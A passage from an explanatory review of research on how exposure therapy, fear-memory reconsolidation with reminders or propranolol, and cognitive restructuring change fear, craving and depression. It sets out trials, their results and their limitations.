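People who avoid the bus don't find out what would happen if they took it. Many who do take it rely on safety behaviours, which are actions meant to prevent a disaster or control fear during a frightening situation. Someone who clutches a phone for the whole journey can conclude that they survived because help was a call away, so they learn little about whether the bus is dangerous. This is why the patient in the exercise above leaves the phone at home. In Kooistra's trial, the therapist would even leave the room if the patient thought that the therapist's absence made disaster more likely.

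Avoidance can't be the whole explanation, though. In *The effect of social anxiety on threat acquisition and extinction*, Wake, Hedger and colleagues (2024) point out that socially anxious people can hardly avoid other people altogether, yet they stay anxious. They also don't seem to have general difficulty unlearning fear, a process called extinction. Wake and colleagues reviewed 23 laboratory experiments and found no reliable link between social anxiety and poor extinction.

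Some people have plenty of safe experiences and still expect the worst, perhaps partly because a social disaster is hard to rule out and they find reasons to discount what happened. *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* (Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who speaks in public without anyone laughing or walking out, and decides that the audience was polite but still found them awkward. Other patients say that this occasion was an exception, or that they managed only because the therapist was there. Psychologists call explaining away good news like this cognitive immunisation.

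The evidence on safety behaviours is mixed. In *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, Hilleke, Lang and colleagues (2025) found no link between safety behaviours and how much fear patients expected or felt among 268 people with panic disorder and agoraphobia (fear of places that are hard to escape from). But they recorded only whether a patient had used any safety behaviour, so humming a tune to stay calm counted the same as sitting down to prevent a faint. They also cite an experiment by Salkovskis and colleagues in which people who used safety behaviours had smaller reductions in anxiety and catastrophic beliefs.

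### Getting used to the fear or disproving the prediction

In 1986 the psychologists Edna Foa and Michael Kozak suggested three signs that exposure is working. The patient first becomes afraid, which shows that the fear memory is active and can be changed by new information. The fear then falls during the exercise, and it falls further from one session to the next. Foa and Kozak attributed these declines to habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. The body's stress response usually drops after 15 to 20 minutes, even if the person does nothing to calm down.

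Michelle Craske, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), has led the main challenge to this account. *Optimizing inhibitory learning during exposure therapy* (Craske, Kircanski and colleagues, 2008) reviewed the evidence and concluded that neither how far fear drops during exposure nor how high it is at the end predicts how well patients do. *Maximizing exposure therapy* (Craske, Treanor and colleagues, 2014) set out an alternative based on extinction. On this inhibitory account, exposure works by building a memory of safety that holds back the memory of danger. In this view, prediction error drives the learning, so therapists should make it as large as possible.

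The two accounts lead to different treatments. A UCLA trial compared these treatments in 89 adults with social anxiety or panic disorder, who had nine weekly sessions. The table combines descriptions from Rosenberg and colleagues and from Simply Psychology's *New Exposure Therapy Focus Improves Anxiety Treatment*.

| | Habituation | Inhibitory learning |
|---|---|---|
| What patients rate before and after | How afraid they are | How likely the feared event is |
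| How the therapist chooses exercises | Moves up a list from the least to the most frightening | Looks for a strong test of the patient's prediction |
| When an exercise ends | When fear has halved, or after 45 minutes | When the patient can tell that the prediction was wrong |
| Homework | Exactly the same exercise again | The same prediction in varied situations |
| Average time in exposure per session | 28 minutes | 11 minutes |

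Varying the situation should also make the safety memory less dependent on the therapist's office. Berwian and colleagues summarise some more unusual techniques that Craske's group recommends for the same reason. Patients may face two feared things separately and then together, or carry a reminder of a successful exposure into new places. Therapists may also let the feared event happen occasionally. For instance, someone who fears rejection could make requests that people will sometimes refuse.

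### Patients who changed their predictions

The German trial is the largest test of the inhibitory account. Pittig and colleagues analysed 8,484 exercises by 651 patients with panic disorder, agoraphobia, social anxiety or several specific phobias, and could relate the ratings to treatment results for 605 of these patients. On average, what happened fell short of patients' fears by 32 points, and patients lowered their expectations by 21 points. A quarter of patients had learning rates below 0.5, and another quarter above 0.83.

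Patients whose expectations changed more improved more, but the size of the violation did not predict who improved. The learning rate was the best predictor. Number of diagnoses, medication, amount of exposure, treatment schedule and initial expectations together explained 7 per cent of the differences in improvement, and adding the learning rate raised this to 18 per cent. The learning rate also predicted improvement within each type of disorder.

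This is weaker evidence against the inhibitory account than it may seem. Since the feared event rarely happens, the size of a patient's violation depends mostly on how strongly the patient expected the event. A patient who is certain of having a heart attack on a bus will be more surprised by an uneventful ride than one who puts the chance at 50%, but may also be more severely ill. The theory predicts that a given patient will learn more from a more surprising exercise, and comparing different patients can't settle whether that is true. Pittig and colleagues tried to correct for this problem by adjusting for initial expectations, and violation still predicted nothing. But larger violations went with larger changes in expectation, as they should if a violation is a first step in learning.

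Changing expectations also may not have caused the improvement. The researchers recorded expectations at every exercise but compared symptoms only before and after treatment, so people who were already feeling better may have found it easier to give up their predictions. A smaller study of public speaking, which Rosenberg and colleagues cite, makes this explanation a little less likely, because faster falls in expectation predicted lower anxiety even after allowing for falls in fear.

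Mood may affect how much people learn from a disproved prediction. Rosenberg and colleagues looked at 77 participants in the UCLA trial, 41 of whom rated their predictions. When these patients strongly expected a bad outcome that then didn't happen, those with more negative moods than other patients lowered their expectations less. Patients also lowered their expectations less at times when they had fewer positive feelings than usual. Mood made no difference to how much fear fell in the 36 patients in the habituation group, but their exercises were designed to continue until fear had halved, which left little room for mood to matter. The mood questionnaire covered the past month, so it can't show whether cheering someone up just before an exercise would help.

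### Trials that emphasise disproved predictions

If exposure therapy works through prediction error, therapists who concentrate on disproving predictions should get better results. Kooistra and colleagues tested this in 60 people with PTSD, most of whom had suffered violence or sexual abuse. Each had a single 90-minute session in which they described the traumatic event aloud. Half of them did so repeatedly for about an hour, and the therapist never asked for predictions. The others used each retelling to test a prediction, for instance that they would faint, lose control or be unable to stop hyperventilating. At first they rated such outcomes 68 per cent likely on average. Their expectations proved wrong in 81 of 88 exercises.

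Before the treatment session and again a week after it, participants listened to a three-minute recording describing their own trauma. At first, the recording raised their heart rate by 3.3 beats a minute more than a dull story about a museum did, but a week after treatment the difference was 0.8. Peak distress fell from 73 to 67 on a 100-point scale, and PTSD symptom scores fell from 55 to 49 out of 80. The two groups did not differ on any of these measures.

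The experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, and one session may be too short for a difference to appear. Concern about specific disasters did fall more in the group that tested predictions (from 41 to 27) than in the other group (from 33 to 28). Kooistra and colleagues found that people who were less concerned after the session tended to have fewer symptoms a week later, and suggest that changed expectations might help over a longer period. But the group that tested predictions began with more concern, and both groups ended at about the same level, so the larger fall may be due to chance.

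In the longer UCLA trial, according to Simply Psychology, the two treatments did equally well on the main measures, which were interviewer-rated distress and patient-reported symptoms at follow-up. But patients who tested their predictions improved faster. Immediately after treatment, 43 per cent of them had a clinically significant improvement in self-reported anxiety, compared with 13 per cent of the habituation group. They had also spent less than half as long in exposure as the habituation group.

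That advantage is striking, but it came from secondary measures, and Craske helped to run the trial and supervise its therapists. The treatments also differed in several ways. Patients who tested predictions also varied their situations, which could have helped even if testing predictions did not. In an earlier experiment on panic-like symptoms, people who continued exposure until they thought disaster less than 5 per cent likely did better than people who had standard exposure, but they also had more exposure, which could explain the difference. The largest comparison, *Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning Approach* (Nadel, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference in the number of responders among 1,328 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Focusing on predictions may therefore make exposure quicker, but patients can improve without that focus.

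### Expecting to be terrified

Many anxious people also expect to feel more fear than they do. The psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed that exposure might help partly by correcting this mistake. Hilleke and colleagues tested the idea with records of 3,376 exercises, which included taking a bus, visiting a supermarket and going into a forest. Before each exercise, patients predicted their peak fear on a scale from 0 to 10, and afterwards they rated the fear they had felt.

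Of the 241 patients with usable ratings for the first bus ride, 127 had expected clearly more fear than they felt, 97 were about right and 17 had expected less. On average, patients predicted a fear of 7.7 for that ride and reached a peak of 5.8. As they repeated the exercises, expected and felt fear both fell by a little over a point. The gap between them barely changed, so patients did not get better at predicting their fear.

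Neither the size of the gap between expected and experienced fear nor any change in it predicted improvement. A larger fall in expected fear went with more improvement on two of the five outcome measures at the end of treatment, and on all five at follow-up. Hilleke and colleagues conclude that patients can improve without having excessive expectations of fear violated. But most patients probably did feel less fear than they expected at least some of the time, so the data show only that patients with larger gaps did not improve more.

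The link with falling expected fear is also partly circular, since one of the main questionnaires measures anxiety before entering feared situations. Someone who expects less fear on the bus will score better on it. Predicting fear also differs from predicting harm. Patients who rightly believe the bus is safe can still be wrong about how frightened they will be, so these results don't contradict those of the German trial.

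### Response and relapse

Many people still have symptoms after exposure therapy. According to *Sweetening fear exposure*, a plan for a trial on public speaking anxiety, around half of patients make clinically meaningful gains, both at the end of treatment and at follow-up. Kooistra and colleagues report that about 30 per cent of people who have exposure for PTSD still have clinical-level symptoms afterwards. The figures depend on how improvement is defined. Across trials of psychotherapy in general, only about a third of people with panic disorder, social anxiety or a specific phobia see their symptoms fall by at least half.

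Relapse is harder to quantify. Wake and colleagues call it common after exposure for social anxiety. Pittig and colleagues note that average gains tend to last or grow in the long run, although some people's symptoms return. The average panic and agoraphobia score of Hilleke's patients likewise fell from 28 to 15 during treatment and was down to 11 at follow-up, but some patients could have gotten worse even as the average improved.

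### Exposure for people who already accept the facts

Most patients' fears in the German trial were not strictly recalcitrant, because the patients thought there was a real chance that the feared event would happen. Their fear rested partly on that belief and eased as the belief changed. Suppose instead that Jane rates the chance of Fido biting her at 0 per cent, then spends an afternoon with him and isn't bitten. Her form would show no violated expectation and no belief to change. If the afternoon still makes her less afraid, it must have changed something other than her stated belief.

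There is some evidence that exposure can work even when there is less belief to disprove. Kooistra and colleagues cite two experiments, one on fear of spiders and one on claustrophobia, in which researchers first used reasoning to make the feared outcome seem less likely. Exposure then worked just as well, though it had less to disprove. *Cognitive Restructuring Before Exposure Therapy or Behavioral Experiments* (Johnco, Norberg and colleagues, 2025) compared challenging people's expectations before exposure with challenging them afterwards. It reports that there may be modest advantages to doing it afterwards, and that larger changes in expectation during exposure went with larger falls in anxiety. Disproving a belief therefore seems to help as well.

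Some fears can't be disproved. *Extinction and beyond* describes a typical patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who fears going to Hell for having blasphemous thoughts. In treatment, the patient repeatedly imagines being in Hell and makes blasphemous statements without praying for forgiveness. Nothing in these sessions could show what happens after death, but the paper reports that its clinicians have often treated such cases successfully. It suggests habituation as one reason. Clinical experience is weaker evidence than a trial. The therapist also gives the patient new information about what the fears mean, which may explain part of the improvement.

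Another explanation is that exposure lowers Jane's cached value, which may have stayed high after she accepted the facts about Fido. Each quiet afternoon would then produce a prediction error, even though her stated expectation was right. A few safe trials similarly reduced the startle response of Wendt's informed students.

Accepting a fact in general may also be easier than believing it when the feared thing is near. In the German trial, patients kept predicting disaster before new exercises, although the disasters they had predicted earlier hadn't happened. Their therapists deliberately chose situations that still frightened them, but the pattern suggests that a lesson learned on a bus doesn't automatically carry over to a lift. Jane might sincerely call Fido harmless while in her kitchen, then put the chance of a bite at 30 per cent when he rests his head on her knee.

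Or Jane may be sure that Fido won't bite but still dread the fear itself, like the air passenger who is afraid of panicking. Kooistra's therapists turned such worries into predictions the patient could test. Someone who predicted that they would be unable to function had to complete a simple task while distressed. Jane could try making a phone call with Fido in the room.

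## Whether a learned fear or craving can be erased

Exposure seems to leave the original fear memory in place, which is why the fear can return. Experiments on rats suggested that interfering with the memory just after the animal recalls it could weaken the memory itself. If this worked in people, one short treatment might end a fear or a craving for good.

### How recall might make a memory unstable

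A new memory is fragile until the brain has made the proteins that stabilise it. Most neuroscientists used to assume that the memory was then fixed. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux tested this assumption in rats that had learned to fear a cue for shock (*Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, 2000). One day or 14 days after training, they presented the cue again as a reminder, then infused the amygdala with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells making proteins. In later tests, the rats had lost the fear. Rats kept the fear if they received the drug without the reminder or six hours after it.

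Nader and colleagues concluded that recall makes a memory unstable again, and that the brain must make new proteins to restabilise it, a process called reconsolidation. Kindt (2018) points out in *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* that the rats' fear was still intact four hours after the drug and had faded by the next day, as one would expect if the drug had stopped the memory from being stored again.

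Reconsolidation may exist to keep memories up to date. If so, a memory should become unstable only when recall brings something new, and Kindt argues that a reminder must contain a prediction error to have any effect. But the surprise has to be small, and several in a row start extinction instead. The idea of latent causes likewise implies that small surprises are most likely to revise an old value.

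Unlike an extinguished fear, an erased one should not return with time, in a new place or after a fresh shock, and people should not relearn it unusually fast. Passing all four tests still wouldn't prove erasure, because the memory might survive in a form that the person can't retrieve. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues, 2019) describes animal experiments in which a second dose of the amnesia-causing drug, just before the test, brought the lost memory back, so the drug had not erased it in those animals.

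### Extinction shortly after a reminder

Anisomycin is too toxic to give to people, but in 2009 Monfils and colleagues reported a method that needs no drug. They exposed rats to the feared cue once. While the memory was supposedly unstable, they began ordinary extinction, repeating the cue without the shock. The fear did not return on any test, apparently because the extinction trials had rewritten the old memory.

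Schiller and colleagues reported the same result in people in 2010. Volunteers saw a blue and a yellow square, and a mild shock to the wrist followed one of them on 37.5 per cent of its showings. The next day everyone went through extinction. The first group saw the square paired with the shock once, without a shock, ten minutes before extinction. The second group saw it six hours before, and the third had no reminder. A day later, skin responses to that square had returned in the second and third groups but not in the first. Some of the volunteers came back after a year and received fresh shocks, and again fear returned only in those from the second and third groups.

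This result attracted great interest because the method seemed simple, safe and lasting. Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) made the main attempt to repeat it, in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data, so they could not adjust the analysis to suit the outcome. They recruited 246 people and analysed 124, half with a reminder ten minutes before extinction and half without. Extinction worked in both groups, but the fear returned in both the next day. The gap between responses to the two squares, scaled to each person's response to the shock, rose from 0.01 in both groups to 0.22 with the reminder and 0.17 without it. Slightly more fear therefore returned with the reminder, but the difference was not significant (d = 0.17). Fresh shocks also brought the fear back equally in both groups. The experiment had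 a 90 per cent chance of detecting a benefit as large as the average in earlier human studies, though it could have missed a much smaller one.

Chalkia's team also found a problem with the original study. They had planned to use the exclusion rules that Schiller and colleagues had published, but those rules would have excluded about three quarters of their first 35 participants. The original paper reported excluding only 8 per cent. According to McIntosh and Chambers (2020), in *The three R's of scientific integrity*, when the team asked for the data, they learned that Schiller's group had dropped around half the people it enrolled, on what Schiller described as "a judgment call after day 1 or 2 data became available".

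Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) reanalysed the data from the 2010 study in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*. They could mostly reproduce the published result when they excluded the same participants as the original study. When they applied any consistent exclusion rule, or included everyone, fear returned to a similar degree whether or not people had seen a reminder. McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect.

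Other laboratories have also reported successes with the method, but only a minority of later studies have replicated the effect, according to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026). *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a more favourable review from 2025, still reports the pattern that Schiller's exclusions produced, in which a reminder ten minutes before extinction, but not six hours before, can reduce fear for at least a year.

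### Propranolol around recall

The other human method uses propranolol, a common blood pressure drug that blocks some effects of noradrenaline. This should indirectly hinder protein production in the amygdala. Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, taught 60 people to fear a picture of a spider by pairing it with shocks. The next day, 20 took 40 milligrams of propranolol and then saw the picture once without a shock. Another 20 took a placebo before the same reminder, and the last 20 took propranolol with no reminder.

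On the third day, the placebo group and the people who had missed the reminder still startled more at the shock picture than at a safe one. In those who had both the drug and the reminder, the difference was gone, and fresh shocks did not bring it back. Yet they rated the likelihood of a shock no differently from the placebo group, so they still knew just as well which picture had come with shocks. Kindt and colleagues acknowledge that no behavioural test could show whether the fear memory was erased or only inaccessible.

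*An abrupt transformation of phobic behavior after a post-retrieval amnesic agent* (Soeter and Kindt, 2015) moved from fears created in the laboratory to fears people already had. The study recruited 45 people who were afraid of spiders, though not all severely enough for a diagnosis. Fifteen spent two minutes near a tarantula and then took propranolol, 15 did the same but took a placebo, and 15 took propranolol without being exposed to the tarantula. People in the first group switched from avoiding spiders to approaching them, and the change lasted at least a year. The other two groups did not improve.

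People who could approach a spider after treatment at first said they were no less afraid of spiders than before. When the researchers asked again at three months, they reported less fear. Cognitive therapy generally assumes that thoughts change first and behaviour follows. In Soeter and Kindt's view, their treatment works in the opposite order: "it targets the fear behavior and subsequently the cognitions may change" (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2015).

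A larger trial from Kindt's laboratory complicates this. In *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial* (2025), Peters, Filmer and colleagues treated 69 people with diagnosed spider phobia. All of them first stood at a tarantula's open terrarium while a researcher sprayed the spider with water to make it move. One group then took propranolol and another took a placebo, and both faced spiders again two days later. A third group took propranolol but did not face spiders again for four weeks.

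Two days after treatment, both groups had improved, and people who had taken propranolol approached the tarantula hardly more than those who had taken the placebo (the Bayes factor was only 1.5). Over the following year, the propranolol group that had encountered spiders early approached the tarantula more than the placebo group did (the Bayes factor was about 35). The propranolol group that waited four weeks to encounter spiders did no better than the placebo group.

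This is hard to reconcile with erasure. If the drug had removed the fear within a day, it should have been gone whenever people next encountered a spider. Stated fear also fell after the early encounter in the placebo group, so a change in behaviour followed by a change in stated fear is not specific to reconsolidation. Standing near a tarantula for several minutes may have worked as ordinary exposure. The researchers also could not show that propranolol had acted on the body, since heart rate and blood pressure fell just as much after the placebo. The advantage a year later still needs an explanation, and Peters and colleagues think disrupted reconsolidation is a plausible one for some of the patients.

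*Mapping memory at scale*, a 2026 review, describes propranolol's effects as encouraging in healthy volunteers but mixed in randomised trials with PTSD patients.

### Craving for heroin and cigarettes

A cue for a drug can trigger craving much as a cue for shock triggers fear, so the same methods might weaken a desire. In 2012 Xue and colleagues tried reminder-extinction with heroin users who had stopped taking the drug. Those reminded of heroin ten minutes before extinction craved it less when they saw heroin cues 1, 30 and 180 days later. In 2017 Germeroth and colleagues had 88 smokers look at smoking cues in long sessions without smoking. Half watched a short smoking video beforehand and half watched a neutral one. A month later, those who had seen the smoking video craved cigarettes less when they saw such cues, and smoked about seven a day compared with ten in the other group.

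These outcomes, particularly the drop in smoking, are more useful than a skin response to a yellow square. Animal studies also support the method more for desire than for fear. Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto, which found that reminders before extinction had a large effect on the return of reward memories in animals but no significant effect on the return of fear. But Chalkia and colleagues called the human results for reward "sparse and heterogeneous". One study they cite, by Bakkour and colleagues, found that the procedure did not influence people's choices between rewarding things.

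Neither trial shows that a craving was erased. The heroin study measured craving but not relapse, and the smokers in the better group were still smoking. Even if people stopped responding to cues entirely, withdrawal and any lasting sensitisation of the brain's "wanting" system might remain.

### Were the failures caused by the wrong reminder?

Defenders of reconsolidation can argue that many failed experiments never made the memory unstable. For reminder-extinction, they point out that some of these experiments added loud noises to measure startle, asked people to rate their expectancy, or used pictures of spiders, any of which might have changed how people learned. But Kindt's 2009 experiment included all three, so if its result was genuine, these features don't generally block reconsolidation. Chalkia and colleagues avoided these changes by copying the original procedure, and still found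 no benefit.

The defence is stronger for propranolol, because an experiment supports it. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, explain how Sevenster and colleagues varied the number of surprises. During training, a shock followed every second showing of a picture. The next day, people saw the picture without shocks and then took propranolol:

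- One showing contained no surprise, since the first showing had never come with a shock. The fear survived.
- Two showings contained one surprise, when the shock due on the second did not come. The fear was much weaker the next day.
- Four showings contained several surprises. The fear survived, although four showings were also too few to extinguish it.

If this is right, two safe pictures can make a memory changeable and four can make it fixed again, so a therapist could easily show too few or too many. Nobody knows exactly what a patient with a real phobia has learned to expect, so nobody can predict how many surprises the treatment will involve.

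Stemerding and colleagues, from the same laboratory, repeated the experiment with 91 people. To make sure participants understood the pattern, the researchers told them that a shock would follow every second showing. This time a single surprise followed by propranolol did not produce the predicted loss of fear. The result is hard to interpret, because the groups that should have stayed afraid did not show a clear fear response on the third day either. In another experiment from 2022, reported in *Better, worse, or different than expected*, propranolol had no more effect after a surprising reminder than after an unsurprising one.

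Researchers have also cited a lack of surprise to explain failed experiments after the fact. *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* (2022) found no benefit from the drug in people having dental surgery. It suggests that the surgery did not surprise patients because it was as unpleasant as they had feared. *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* (2014) suggests that its participants had learned the link with shock too weakly to be surprised when no shock came, but calls this "only a *post hoc* explanation".

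Such explanations may be true, but they are hard to test because no one can observe reconsolidation in a living person. Researchers infer that a memory became unstable from the later loss of fear. If fear persists, they can infer that the memory stayed stable, so no failure would count against the theory. Kindt has tried to solve this problem by using expectancy ratings as a separate sign of instability. A change in ratings after the reminder suggests that it contained a surprise, but even a slight fall during the reminder suggests that extinction has begun and the chance to disrupt the memory has passed. The range between too little surprise and too much is therefore narrow. A fair test would set the reminder and the ratings that count as success in advance, then compare propranolol with a placebo only in people who meet that standard.

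### Whether information does the work

Nobody has yet clearly shown that a learned fear or craving can be erased in people. The best-known evidence for reminder-extinction no longer holds up. Propranolol has produced some striking losses of fear, but many of these results come from one laboratory, which has not always been able to repeat them.

Suppose that both methods work, at least sometimes. In reminder-extinction, both groups learn that the square now appears without a shock, but at different times. Success would mean that information can weaken an old aversion if it arrives while the memory is open, although people get this information from experience, not from being told. They would not have to forget anything. Elizabeth Phelps, who worked on the 2010 study, told the British Psychological Society that all its participants could still remember that the square had come with shocks.

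Propranolol gives a person no information. The reminder has to contain a small surprise, but on this theory the surprise only opens the memory to change, and the drug weakens it. Kindt compares the procedure to neurosurgery more than to psychotherapy. In the 2009 result, the expectation of a shock outlasted the startle after propranolol, whereas in instructed extinction the startle briefly outlasted the expectation. This kind of treatment might suit Jane, who has no false belief about Fido left to correct, but it would not be a case of facts changing a fear. Brandt would not have counted it, since he excluded even relaxation from his procedure.

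The patients in Peters's trial did learn something about themselves, however. Those who improved most over the year had met a spider again within days of taking the drug and found that they could go nearer than they expected. Peters and colleagues suspect that this discovery made the change last. It added little to the patients' knowledge of spiders, which most people with a phobia already know to be mostly harmless.

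## Whether changing beliefs in therapy changes emotions

Cognitive therapy, unlike propranolol, tries to give a frightened person reasons to be less afraid. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed it for depression in the 1960s, on the theory that events trigger thoughts and thoughts trigger emotions, so correcting a distorted thought should relieve the emotion. It is the closest thing in clinical practice to Brandt's procedure, although a therapist guides the reflection.

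### A worked thought record

In Beck's central technique, cognitive restructuring, people write down an upsetting thought, weigh the evidence for it and look for a more accurate one. Berwian and colleagues illustrate it with the employee described earlier, who fears being fired over a mistake. The table follows their example, but the ratings are invented.

| Step | What the employee writes |
|---|---|
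| Situation | I made a mistake at work |
| Automatic thought | My boss will find out and fire me (belief: 80%) |
| Emotion | Fear (75 out of 100) |
| Evidence for | My last boss punished my mistakes |
| Evidence against | My present boss has praised my work and offered me a promotion three months ago. A colleague who reported a mistake kept their job |
| Alternative thought | My boss may ask me to correct the mistake but won't fire me (belief: 85%) |
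| New rating of the automatic thought | 20% |
| New rating of the emotion | Fear (45 out of 100) |

The therapist mostly asks questions, so that the employee finds the alternative independently, and may then press the employee to defend it. Beck's daughter, Judith Beck, argues in *Why CBT Therapists Don't Challenge Clients' Cognitions and Why It Matters* that therapists should examine a thought with the client rather than tell the client it is wrong. Later sessions may address a core belief behind the thought, such as "I am terrible at my job". Core beliefs often date from childhood and are harder to change.

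In the example, belief in the automatic thought falls by three quarters and fear falls by less than half. A real record like this couldn't show that the drop in belief caused the drop in fear, since ten minutes of calm writing might also have reduced the fear.

Supporters of cognitive therapy claim that patients improve, that they improve because their beliefs change, and that disputing thoughts adds something to behavioural methods. Each claim needs separate evidence. A depressed woman might start seeing her friends again, feel better, and only then stop thinking of herself as a failure. Or seeing her friends might change her mind about herself, which might then lift her mood. In the second case, a change of belief would have helped her even though nobody disputed her thoughts.

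Patients almost certainly improve. National Elf Service's *One therapy, many disorders* reports that the meta-analyses by Cuijpers and colleagues cover 375 trials and more than 32,000 people. The size of the benefit depends partly on the comparison group, because people on a waiting list do worse than people who receive general health advice. The other two claims are much less certain.

### Treating depression without disputing thoughts

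In 1996 Neil Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 150 adults with major depression to one of three treatments. One group had only behavioural activation, which encourages people to do more enjoyable or worthwhile things. The second group also learned to question automatic thoughts, and the third had full cognitive therapy, which added work on core beliefs. The same four experienced cognitive therapists delivered all three treatments. The full therapy did no better than either of the partial treatments, at the end of treatment or six months later. *Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Depression* (Gortner, Gollan and colleagues, 1998) reports a two-year follow-up of 137 participants, in which the full therapy was no better at preventing relapse either.

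Participants were randomly assigned to treatments, so the experiment was a fair test of whether disputing thoughts adds anything. But with about 50 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small benefit, as *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive therapy versus behavioural activation for adults* points out. Rehm (2009), in *Looking at the components of treatment for depression*, argues that the results don't establish activation as the essential ingredient, because no group worked on thoughts alone, and such a group might have done just as well.

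The experiment also provides little evidence about whether belief change produces recovery. People who had only activation changed their negative thinking as much as people who had the full therapy. Changed beliefs could therefore have helped all three groups, or they could have resulted from feeling better.

Larger comparisons support Jacobson's main finding. In *Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression*, Richards, Ekers and colleagues (2016) assigned 440 adults to activation or cognitive behavioural therapy. A year later, both groups averaged 8.4 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Ciharova's network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons between treatments, found no significant differences among activation, cognitive restructuring and the full therapy. A 2006 trial suggested that activation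 was better than cognitive therapy for severe depression, but Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019) noted in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT)* that nobody had replicated this result.

### Adding and removing one technique at a time

A trial that compares whole treatments can't isolate the effect of one technique, because the treatments differ in several ways at once. Researchers can isolate it with a factorial trial, in which they randomly decide, separately for each technique, whether a participant receives it.

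Watkins, Newbold and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*, tested seven techniques with 767 depressed adults. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by an average of 7.8 points during treatment. People who learned to challenge their thoughts improved no more than people who did not. Only absorption training, which teaches people to immerse themselves in rewarding activities, made a detectable difference, and only at the six-month follow-up. Watkins and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to natural recovery, hope, and things all the techniques had in common, such as making active plans.

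*Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025) gives a more favourable result. This Japanese trial randomly assigned techniques to 3,936 adults whose symptoms were too mild for a diagnosis of major depression. One comparison group waited six weeks for treatment, another read general health advice, and a third only filled in the PHQ-9 every week.

| Group | Average fall in PHQ-9 score after six weeks |
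|---|---|
| Waiting for treatment | 1.3 |
| Health advice | 1.8 |
| Weekly questionnaire only | 2.5 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 3.1 |
| Behavioural activation | 3.5 |
| Both techniques | 3.4 |

Cognitive restructuring did better than all three comparisons, but only 0.6 points better than the weekly questionnaire. Adding it to activation gave no extra benefit in the first six weeks. The trial's estimates imply that by week 26 restructuring had a benefit of about 0.9 points by itself and 0.4 points when added to activation, but the difference between those figures is very uncertain.

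The two trials conflict less than they seem to. In Watkins's trial, people who did not learn thought challenging still received about three other techniques on average, so it could show a benefit only by adding to the effect of those. Restructuring may help people when used alone but add little when they are already doing something useful. Neither trial shows how restructuring works when it does. Random assignment can show that teaching the technique improved people's mood, but filling in a thought record might do that by interrupting worry or giving someone a sense of control, even if their beliefs stay the same.

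### Whether beliefs change before symptoms

Researchers use mediation analysis to test whether belief change explains recovery. They measure beliefs and symptoms in treated and untreated people, then calculate how much of the treatment's effect on symptoms goes along with its effect on beliefs. The result is only suggestive unless beliefs change before symptoms do.

Longmore and Worrell (2007), in *Do we need to challenge thoughts in cognitive behavior therapy?*, reviewed both kinds of evidence. They found little sign that cognitive techniques made therapy more effective, and little support for the idea that changes in thinking caused the improvement. The psychologist Stefan Hofmann (not the Hofmann who studied evaluative conditioning) replied that errors and misconceptions had led them to misread the research. Worrell and Longmore (2008) published a rebuttal, *Challenging Hofmann's negative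 thoughts*. Even if disputing thoughts adds nothing to activation, thoughts may still matter, because activation changes them too.

*The effects of cognitive behavior therapy for adult depression on dysfunctional thinking*, a meta-analysis by Cristea and colleagues, found that cognitive behavioural therapy reliably reduced dysfunctional thoughts, but no more than other psychotherapies or drugs did overall. The comparison with drugs rested on only four studies. Cristea and colleagues acknowledge two opposite explanations. Every successful treatment may work by changing thoughts, whatever its method, or dysfunctional thoughts may be a symptom of depression that lifts when the depression does.

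Only studies that establish which change came first can distinguish between these readings, and many don't. In *Testing Mechanisms of Change for Text Message–Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a fall in distorted thinking accounted for 41 per cent of the treatment's effect on young adults' depression. Increased activity accounted for 57 per cent and reduced brooding for 50 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the changes overlapped. When the researchers analysed all three together, distorted thinking no longer had a significant effect of its own. They measured changes in thinking and depression over the same three months, so either could have come first.

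*Mediating Mechanisms in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Childhood OCD* measured beliefs and symptoms four times in 58 children with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Changes in symptoms explained between 36 and 43 per cent of the changes in beliefs within the same period. Neither kind of change predicted the other in a later period, so the study can't establish whether symptoms change first, as the same-period result seems to suggest, or beliefs do, as in Beck's theory.

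Trials of therapy for social anxiety give somewhat stronger evidence that changing beliefs changes emotions. *More than doubling the clinical benefit of each hour of therapist time* compared online and face-to-face cognitive therapy with a waiting list, with 34 people in each group. The processes that the therapy targets had changed by mid-treatment, and this partly accounted for lower anxiety at the end. This order is consistent with changes in thinking reducing anxiety, but people whose anxiety had already fallen by mid-treatment might have been thinking differently for that reason.

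*Mediators of outcome in adolescent psychotherapy and their implications for theories* counted 80 tests of whether changes in thinking mediated the benefits of therapy for young people. Of these, 57 were significant, including ten of the 11 on negative thoughts. This count may be too favourable, since researchers are more likely to publish positive results. It also can't show that thinking changed before the young people improved if the original studies didn't establish this. The review cites an earlier one in which only 12 of 35 studies of depression met the requirement that the supposed cause change first.

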